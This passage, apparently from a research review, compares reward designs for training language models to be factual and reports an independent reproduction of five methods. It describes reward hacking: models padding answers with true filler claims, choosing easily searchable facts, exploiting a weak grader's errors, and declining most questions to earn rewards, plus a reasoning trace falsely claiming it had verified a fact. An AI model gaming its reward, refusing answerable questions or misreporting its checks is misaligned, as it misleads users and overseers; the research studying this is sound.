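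During training, the reasoning and the answers both lengthened quickly and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to list the strategies in the reasoning. Synthesis, summary, explanation and comparison were common, whereas reasoning about mathematics typically uses calculation and backtracking.

In a published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model names a false founder, gives an exact number of emergency visits and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a staff psychiatrist. The trained model's answer leaves all of this out and adds the street address. Its reasoning includes the remark that the address should be correct because "I've verified it before", although the model had no search tool. A chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that any checking took place.

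All the trained models in the comparison reason before answering. The gains show that the full method works as measured by VeriScore, but a model trained with the same reward to answer directly might have improved just as much.

### Training and testing with the same evaluator

During training, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the claims and Llama 3.1 8B to judge helpfulness. In the tests, they used VeriScore's original fine-tuned models to label the claims and GPT-4o to judge helpfulness. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one language model.

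Both versions still rely on Google results, so a policy can raise its score by choosing facts that are easy to find. Suppose an answer about Varga makes 20 claims, all true. Ten are widely documented, and the search finds support for 90% of them. The other ten are obscure, and the search finds support for only half. Measured precision is 70%. If training changes the mix to 16 well-known facts and four obscure ones, precision rises to 82%, although every claim was true before and after.

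The size of this effect in FactGRPO is unknown. In a human audit, Amatya and colleagues found support for about a third of the claims that VeriScore had rejected, so the effect is possible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may have adapted the model to what VeriScore scores highly. They did no human evaluation because of the cost.

Other groups' results with this kind of reward are mixed. *Only Say What You Know* tested a VeriScore reward as a baseline on five benchmarks. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.2) and Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.9). On Factory, where Chen and colleagues had their largest gain, all three Qwen models got worse. Amatya and colleagues reran FactGRPO with about a tenth of the training steps. Precision rose only slightly, and the answers still contained many true but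 irrelevant claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) copied the 10% length limit for their DPO baseline but argue that graded rewards of this kind are too easy to hack.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

FactGRPO scores only the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning cost nothing unless they reach the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a study from December 2025, tested whether it helps to check the reasoning too. They trained two reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a version of GRPO on a mixture of tasks:

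- short trivia questions and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution;
- questions about a long document in the prompt;
- open-ended questions to answer from memory, which a language model wrote from trivia questions that MiMo-7B got right on some attempts but not all. The judge could see reference documents for these, but the model in training could not.

For a short question, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a response such as "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer. A long answer received 1 only if the judge found support for every claim. Wang and colleagues then subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

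The researchers compared checking every claim in the reasoning, ignoring the reasoning, and checking the model's own summary of it. Checking every claim was expensive. It improved results on FACTS Grounding, a test with supplied documents, but worsened them on LongFact. The researchers suggest that the judge marked tentative ideas as false claims even though the model later corrected them. They dropped full checking and used the other two options in the main experiments. The table gives the percentage of supported claims, then the number of claims per answer.

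| Model and what the reward checks | FACTS Grounding | FActScore biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, untrained | 85.2 / 14.2 | 19.1 / 19.7 | 84.7 / 23.3 |
| Answer only | 95.4 / 6.2 | 32.7 / 9.6 | 90.5 / 15.9 |
| Answer and summary | 94.0 / 5.4 | 27.2 / 11.3 | 91.2 / 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.6 / 8.5 | 28.7 / 16.6 | 89.9 / 22.6 |
| Answer only | 92.6 / 4.5 | 52.2 / 5.2 | 96.2 / 11.2 |
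| Answer and summary | 93.1 / 4.2 | 75.7 / 8.0 | 97.3 / 14.7 |

Checking the summary changed accuracy by less than two points on FACTS Grounding and LongFact. On biographies, it helped Qwen greatly but hurt MiMo. Both results are hard to interpret because there were only 100 prompts and one run of each kind. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning brings little benefit for long answers.

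Training improved accuracy in every case, but the answers contained far fewer claims. For Qwen on LongFact, supported claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11 with answer-only checking and to 14 with the summary. This happens because the reward favors answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a one-claim answer scores 0.95 on average, or 0.75 after the full penalty for giving little information. A 20-claim answer avoids the penalty, but all its claims are supported only 36% of the time. Under FactGRPO's precision term, the same 20 claims would score about 0.90 on average and the single claim about 0.48.

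Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. The first added a bonus when a language-model judge found an answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this hardly increased the number of claims. They think the judge kept favoring the shorter answers because the long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the model for matching the untrained model's number of claims, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the options they tried.

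Refusals account for part of the improvement. The trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the biography prompts, and the study counts each refusal as fully accurate. By that measure, accuracy rose from 5% to 44%, so most of the "accurate" answers were probably refusals. Refusal also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say when the answer was unknown. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions.

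Ratings of reasoning steps may be more useful as information than as a penalty. In *Only Say What You Know*, VeriScore rates each reasoning step, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer without the content of unreliable steps. The model then learns to write the reasoning, the ratings and the revised answer. Average F1 rose to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.1 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 68.0 and 69.2 with VeriScore as the reward. Training on the revised answers without the ratings gave 67.8 and 69.7. Because the ratings stay in the text, a model can include a doubtful idea in its reasoning, mark it as unreliable and leave it out of the answer. A penalty on every false claim would make the model less likely to include such ideas in its reasoning.

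## All-or-nothing and checklist rewards (Binary RAR, KLCF and rubrics)

FactGRPO's reward gives partial credit, so an answer can earn more without correcting any of its errors. Suppose a biography of Ilona Varga makes five claims, and only the claim that she earned a doctorate in Vienna is false. Its precision is 80%. The model can raise precision to 92% by adding eight safe statements, such as that botanists study plants, while leaving the false claim in place.

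One remedy, Binary RAR (October 2025), gives no reward unless the whole answer passes. KLCF and later rubric methods take the opposite approach, listing what a complete answer should contain and rewarding the policy for covering it.

### One verdict for the whole answer (Binary RAR)

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues, a different group from FactGRPO's developers, train models with a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

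1. GPT-4.1 selects WildChat prompts whose answers contain checkable facts.
2. Before training, a Google search based on the recorded WildChat answer collects up to ten web pages per prompt. Prompts with fewer than three pages drop out.
3. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer alongside those passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
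5. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

Skipping claim extraction makes this two to four times faster than VeriScore. Unlike VeriScore, it counts only contradictions as errors, so a true but obscure detail isn't penalized, and neither is an invented prize if the passages don't mention prizes.

Partial credit can train a model to be vague because a search has to confirm every detail of a claim. "Varga studied in Central Europe" is easier to support than "Varga took her doctorate in Prague in 1927", so the vaguer version may score higher under VeriScore even when both are true. Under Binary RAR, the specific version already earns full reward if it is true, so making it vaguer gains nothing, but making a claim that is probably false vaguer still improves the chance of a reward.

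A binary signal also filters out small evaluator errors. If VeriScore's search misses some evidence, error-free answers can get slightly different precisions, and GRPO can magnify these differences. Binary RAR would give all these answers a reward of 1, so the noise would not affect the policy. Larger errors do more damage. If the judge wrongly fails one of eight correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. This is more likely for long answers, because they contain more claims that the judge could wrongly flag.

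The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, then Qwen3-4B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about other real-world subjects. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
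|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 / 66.2 | 60.6 / 68.7 | 54.7 / 41.7 | 61.6 / 58.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 / 58.7 | 57.2 / 68.5 | 53.0 / 39.6 | 61.2 / 58.1 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4 / 68.1 | 58.4 / 67.2 | 55.0 / 42.3 | 60.6 / 56.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 / 46.9 | 42.3 / 62.2 | 42.2 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 57.5 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 / 37.7 | 27.6 / 41.9 | 53.9 / 43.0 | 62.2 / 58.2 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. On long answers, Binary RAR beat VeriScore by a large margin for the smaller model but by only 3 points for the larger one, Qwen3-8B. The difference for Qwen3-8B is clearer on AlpacaEval, where training with VeriScore lowered the score by 12.5 points and training with Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. Part of that gap may exist because the VeriScore baseline appears to have lacked the relevance term that raised FactGRPO's win rate.

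The training judge was a Qwen model that checked only for contradictions. The long-answer test used GPT-4.1 models as evaluators and required support for each claim, so the gains are unlikely to be an artefact of the training judge.

Chen and colleagues also tried three intermediate rewards, all of which hurt helpfulness:

- VeriScore precision turned into pass or fail at 0.5, which remained sensitive to style.
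- The share of claims that no document contradicts, which the policy raised by adding true but less relevant statements.
- A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge, which the policy raised by adopting styles the judge favoured.

So neither a binary score nor a contradiction test was enough by itself.

### Does silence earn full reward?

Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing and the judge is instructed not to count omissions as errors. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy from saying too little.

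This can work because the formula behind DPO reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β). All passing answers have the same r, so their relative frequencies don't change. With β at 0.001, failing answers almost disappear, so the ideal policy is effectively the reference model with its failing answers removed.

Suppose the reference model writes a long biography of Varga 95% of the time and a short one 5% of the time, and that 10% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones pass. After ideal training, 32% of the biographies would be short. For a famous person, where 70% of the long biographies pass, only 6% would be short, so training shortens answers most on the subjects the model knows least about.

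Real training only approximates this. In an ablation with β = 0.001, the policy learned to write overly short answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues also stopped any run that lost more than 10% on one of the skill tests, which helps explain why those scores held up.

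After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). This is strong evidence, at least for this task, against the worry that shorter responses lose correct information. But most of the claims in the biographies were wrong before training, so the model could cut many without losing correct ones.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer.

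### Calibration-aware generation and a second comparison

The gains were much smaller in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026). It trained five models with each reward as baselines for its own method, calibration-aware generation. Its VeriScore reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
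|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

The two rewards' average F1 scores differed by less than 0.7 points for every model. Neither improved precision much. The Llama models improved by making more supported claims, the reverse of what Binary RAR did to Qwen's biographies in the original experiments. The results conflict most for Qwen3-8B on biographies, where Binary RAR lowered precision from 30.7% to 29.6%, while Chen and colleagues had measured a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. The evaluators differed, and the baseline runs may have been shorter or less carefully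 tuned, but Binary RAR's large gains don't appear in every setup.

In calibration-aware generation, as described earlier, GPT-5 rewrites the training answers without the content of reasoning steps that VeriScore rates as unreliable. The paper justifies the cutoff with a simple decision rule. If including a correct step is worth u₁ and including a wrong one costs u₂, the model should keep a step when its probability of being correct is at least

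$$\tau^* = \frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

If the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct step, the cutoff is 75%. In practice, the researchers chose the cutoff by search.

In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision had risen from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers contained nothing new. After training on such answers, the five models gained 7.5 to 10.6 points of precision. Recall fell for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models. The trained models also use the ratings they write. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

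For smaller models, the researchers added a distillation stage. The small model writes the text and learns to match the token probabilities of a larger trained model from the same family. This raised Qwen3-4B's F1 from 63.2 to 66.1. VeriScore produced both the training labels and the test scores, so part of the method's lead may be specific to that evaluator.

### Rewarding what the model can already say (KLCF)

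A checklist gives the policy a reason to write more than the minimum. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build one for each question from the model's own knowledge. Their framework, KLCF, does all the fact-checking before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The pre-trained model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B checks them against a 2025 copy of Wikipedia.
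3. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist of about 11 items.
4. The supported and refuted claims train a truthfulness model, which judges claims from memory. The 14-billion-parameter version was right 83.5% of the time on a balanced test.

During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Checklist recall is the share of all items that are consistent. Checklist precision is the share of consistent items among those the answer addresses. The truthfulness reward is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. The best weights were ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness. The reward also has smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

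Suppose Varga's checklist says that she was a botanist, grew up in Szeged, took her doctorate in Prague and catalogued mosses. With invented truthfulness scores, three answers would earn the following:

| Answer | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | KLCF | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist only | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1 |
| All four items, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
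| Botanist, mosses, Vienna, Kossuth Prize | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 |

Binary RAR gives the first two answers the same reward, whereas KLCF gives a higher reward to the complete one. Even under KLCF, an answer with one safe claim gets a higher reward than an answer with two correct claims and two errors.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the pre-trained model. All figures are percentages. LongFact recall uses a target of 64 supported claims, and the win rate compares each trained model with the untrained one.

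| Reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8 | 68.5 | 61.4 | n/a |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |
| KLCF | 61.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |

The two parts have opposite effects, as intended. The checklist produced fuller answers with more errors, while the truthfulness model produced more accurate answers that omitted a lot. With the truthfulness model, recall on LongWiki, another long-form benchmark, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. The 94.6% win rate was against a pre-trained model that had not been trained as an assistant, so it is less impressive than it looks.

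KLCF's advantage was smaller when training started from a distilled reasoning model. A reward combining FActScore with the number of claims reached an F1 of 68.5 on LongFact, compared with 69.2 for KLCF, and scored slightly higher than KLCF on Factory (24.7 against 24.2).

In a published example about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the assistant gives the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school before KLCF training. After KLCF training, it gets all three right, but it also adds long passages about Clooney's influence and philanthropy that are too general to check.

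The saving in computation is clearer. KLCF scored an answer in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore, with all three running in parallel. It made no searches and read about 1,500 tokens per answer, while VeriScore read about 334,000. In training, KLCF's reward took 127 seconds per step instead of FActScore's 1,056, which cut the whole step from 1,141 seconds to 212. Preparation took about 20 hours on four GPUs, but each step saves about 15 minutes on 16 GPUs, so the saved GPU time offsets the preparation after about 20 steps.

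The checklist covers only facts that the pre-trained model produced in eight attempts and that Wikipedia supports. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to state facts it learned in pre-training rather than learn new ones.

### Rubrics for each question

A rubric can also include points that the model would never have raised. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash independently list what a good answer to each question should cover, then used GPT-OSS-120B to merge the two lists. Each point is required or optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for the share of required points it covers. It can earn the other 0.2, for optional points, only if it covers all the required ones.

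The August 2026 study compared five rewards built from this coverage score C, a grounding score G and a relevance score. G is 1 only if every factual sentence has support, either from a supplied document or from reliable general knowledge. This is stricter than Binary RAR, which accepts unsupported sentences that nothing contradicts. The relevance score is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. The most balanced reward was

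$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, then for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Grounding is the percentage of answers in which G is 1. The last column is the win rate against a fixed model on creative writing, which the training did not include.

| Reward | Grounding | Rubric coverage | Claims | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
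| Untrained | 21.4 / 20.6 | 45.9 / 36.4 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 20.8 / 4.6 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 / 51.2 | 33.4 / 16.3 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 10.8 / 1.6 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 30.8 / 49.6 | 41.8 / 22.3 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 20.6 / 2.4 |
| Grounding, rubric | 25.8 / 49.9 | 48.0 / 45.7 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 18.0 / 2.8 |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 27.3 / 38.2 | 49.9 / 46.1 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 29.2 / 5.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 / 14.9 | 54.6 / 52.8 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 37.6 / 5.6 |

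These results complicate the case for all-or-nothing rewards. Rewarding grounding alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage and made creative writing worse. In early runs with the Llama model, answers got shorter within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effect. Only the three-part reward improved grounding, coverage and creative writing for both models.

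The combined reward still favors caution. A fully supported one-sentence answer that covers one of five required points earns at least 0.56, while an answer that covers all five and half the optional points but has one unsupported sentence earns at most 0.46.

Qwen's averages also don't show how much worse it got at writing biographies from memory. The untrained model fully grounded about 10% of them, while every trained version fully grounded less than 1%. Coverage also fell, from about 39% to under 5%, with every reward. This test accounts for about 70% of the drop in Qwen's average coverage under the grounding-only reward, so the Llama results are better evidence that this reward suppresses content. Wang and colleagues attribute the near-zero grounding scores to the models' limited knowledge of the biographies' subjects, but that doesn't explain why Qwen got worse.

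### When the policy learns the grader's mistakes

A rubric is only useful if the grader applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two graders. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. The panel, which was not used in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

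With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the policy's grader that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The other model reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

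Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A grader making the last mistake would accept "Varga studied abroad" for a criterion that requires mentioning her doctorate in Prague.

Checking every training run with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to cover the rubric's points without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak grader it stopped narrowing at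 about the time real progress stopped.

Even a perfect grader cannot penalize what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model on about 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

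The likely cause is the balance of the criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% penalized errors or other unwanted content. On HealthBench, whose criteria put 22.5% of their weight on such penalties, the same trained model's factual correctness fell by only 0.4 points. The prompts also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the balance caused the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this directly by reweighting the criteria or adding penalties for specific errors.

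## An independent test of five methods

Most of the results so far come from the groups that developed the methods, and each group chose its own base model, training data and evaluator. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH. They rebuilt each method in a setup close to the original, then applied each one to the same base model and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

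### Two methods built for short answers

KnowRL and FAITH train on questions with a known short answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, aimed to reduce hallucination in reasoning models. The model first imitates about 1,800 worked examples by DeepSeek-R1, a stage called the cold start, and then trains with GRPO. The reward has three parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the reasoning and answer are in the required format, −1 if not.
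- **Answer:** +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer, −1 for a wrong answer.
- **Facts in the reasoning:** for a wrong answer only, up to 1 extra point, depending on how many claims in the reasoning Wikipedia supports. Fifteen supported claims earn the full point.

Let p be the chance that an attempted answer is correct. Without the third part, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. If the reasoning earns half a point for its facts, the threshold drops to 60%.

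On hard questions, this reward favours declining almost everything. Ren and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult short questions. After KnowRL, the share of questions it declined rose from 20% to 41%, and the share it got wrong fell from 78% to 58%. The share it got right stayed at 1.7%. Ren and colleagues regard this as the intended effect, since the model stopped guessing at many questions it couldn't answer. When they penalized refusals instead, the share of wrong answers rose again.

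*FAITH* adds a sentence to each prompt describing how well the model knows the answer. For training, it samples six answers to each question and uses them to assign one of four states, which combine two labels. The model "has knowledge" if at least one of the six answers is correct, and it is "honest" if all six have the same meaning. With the state described in the prompt, *FAITH* fine-tunes the model on the correct answers and then trains it with PPO. For new questions, a second model predicts the state. A third model, the rectifier, can then use retrieved passages to correct the answer.

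The PPO reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus between −2 and +2 for the state. In the published formula, the bonus depends only on the question, so a guess and a refusal receive the same bonus. A refusal cannot earn the point for correctness, so the model has no reason to refuse.

Most of FAITH's published gains come from its first stage, fine-tuning with the states. For Llama 3 8B, average precision (the share of known questions that the model answers correctly) was 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 72.3% after the first stage, 73.8% after PPO and 74.3% with the rectifier.

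### Results in the original setups

The table compares published and reproduced results. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: lead over the standard recipe in biography precision | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: AlpacaEval win rate against the standard recipe | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama 3 model: change in F1@100 | +7.34 | +2.68 |
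| FactAlign, Gemma 2B retrained: change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.64 |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: precision on Alpaca Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH: average gain in precision from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

**FLAME.** Amatya and colleagues retrained all four versions of Llama 2 70B, from plain fine-tuning to full FLAME. Standard DPO again lowered the precision of biographies, from 53.9% to 51.6%, while FLAME's version of DPO lowered it only from 54.6% to 54.2%. FLAME also scored 2.5 points higher than the standard recipe on Alpaca Fact, but 0.6 points lower on FAVA, where Lin and colleagues had reported a 6.0-point lead for FLAME.

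The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold, though differences in the reproduction may be partly why. After FLAME's fine-tuning stage alone, the win rate was 19.3%, compared with 29.1% in the original, so most of the shortfall existed before DPO began. In that stage, Amatya and colleagues had omitted the examples that teach the model to judge answers. They also used a newer judge, but that probably explains little of the shortfall, because the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 26.1%, close to the original 27.1%.

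The released **FactAlign** model's gain is fairly solid. On 190 questions, its supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and its unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The 95% confidence interval for the change in F1@100 is +1.28 to +4.15. Both models' answers had about 46 claims, far fewer than the 120 to 130 in Huang and Chen's tests, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

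The failed retraining is weaker evidence because Amatya and colleagues left out the general preference data. Gemma had not improved without that data in Huang and Chen's tests either. The model card on Hugging Face lists such a dataset among those used for the released model, so the full recipe remains untested.

**KnowRL.** The gain on SimpleQA reproduced, but it does not mean that the model knew more, because the measure leaves out declined questions. On 500 questions, the original model declined 10.2% and got nine right, which is 2.0% of its attempts. The released KnowRL model declined 93.0% and got two right, which is 5.7% of its 35 attempts.

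How often the model declines also depends heavily on the training settings. The learning rate in the released code is ten times the one given in the paper. In all four runs that Amatya and colleagues made with the released settings or without the cold start, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the training questions. With the cold start and the paper's learning rate, it declined only 0.2%. They also found a bug in the released code that keeps much of the reasoning from reaching the fact-checker, but fixing it did not stop the model from declining most questions.

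The **FactGRPO** run used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. The reward hardly changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, but the number of supported claims fell on both. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that these results are little evidence of how the method performs with full-length training.

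But the short run can't explain everything. In the original experiments, fine-tuning before GRPO raised precision by about 10 points on both sets. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 3,000 released examples and found no gain (35.3% against 35.1% on biographies, 61.6% against 61.8% on Alpaca Fact). One possible reason is that the trained model wrote its reasoning and answer in the required format for only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca Fact prompts.

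**FAITH.** Amatya and colleagues trained every component of FAITH except the rectifier. PPO clearly raised precision on two of the four question sets. The trained model almost never declined a question, even though the state predictor classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the set. This is expected, because the reward never favours a refusal.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released files. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time the study appeared. That group supplied the rectifier's training data and confirmed that the settings for Llama 3 were lost.

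### The common test

For the second part, Amatya and colleagues started every method from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the final stage of each with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The short-answer tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and TruthfulQA, graded by GPT-4o. The long-answer tests were 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca Fact prompts, scored with VeriScore.

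The table gives the results in percent. The first precision figure covers all claims, and the second covers only those that a language model judged relevant to the prompt. F1@20 also covers only relevant claims. On the long-answer tests, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct / declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1@20 | Alpaca Fact: precision |
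|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 | 35.1 / 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 / 49.1 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 85.1 | 42.4 | 33.8 / 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 / 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 81.3 | 43.5 | 34.3 / 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 / 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 82.2 | 40.3 | 28.1* / 23.7* | 29.1* | 58.2 / 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 41.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 / 30.1 | 34.2* | 62.4 / 47.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.4 / 37.2* | 3.6* | 10.1* / 9.7* |

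No method brought a substantial gain. Two of the long-answer results, both on biographies, are significantly better than the untrained model's. The first is FAITH's higher precision, which is an artefact of its one-sentence answers. These average three words and 0.4 supported claims. The second is FactGRPO's F1@20, which is 1.7 points higher than the untrained model's. The target of 20 is the median number of claims in an earlier pool of models. When Amatya and colleagues added the final FactGRPO model to the pool, the median rose to 23, and with that target the gain was no longer significant.

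FactGRPO also answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, 52 instead of 34, but only because it attempted more. Its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18 points and FAITH lost 25.

Nearly all these changes came from the fine-tuning stages. Before reinforcement learning, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6% and KnowRL's precision on biographies to 27.0%. The reinforcement learning or preference training that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and long-answer scores by less than 3, and none of these differences was significant. Amatya and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether a method trains on fresh or stored answers, but this seems premature because neither kind of training had much effect in these runs.

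### Filler claims and the FactGRPO reward

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him. It then said that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. The precision term of the reward gave this answer 0.93. A reply that said only that the model had no information about Suarez would contain no claims and would get 0, or 0.1 if the relevance judge preferred it to the reference answer.

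That example comes from a first run, which left out the relevance term by mistake. In a second run with the full reward, answers with more filler still received higher rewards on average. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3.

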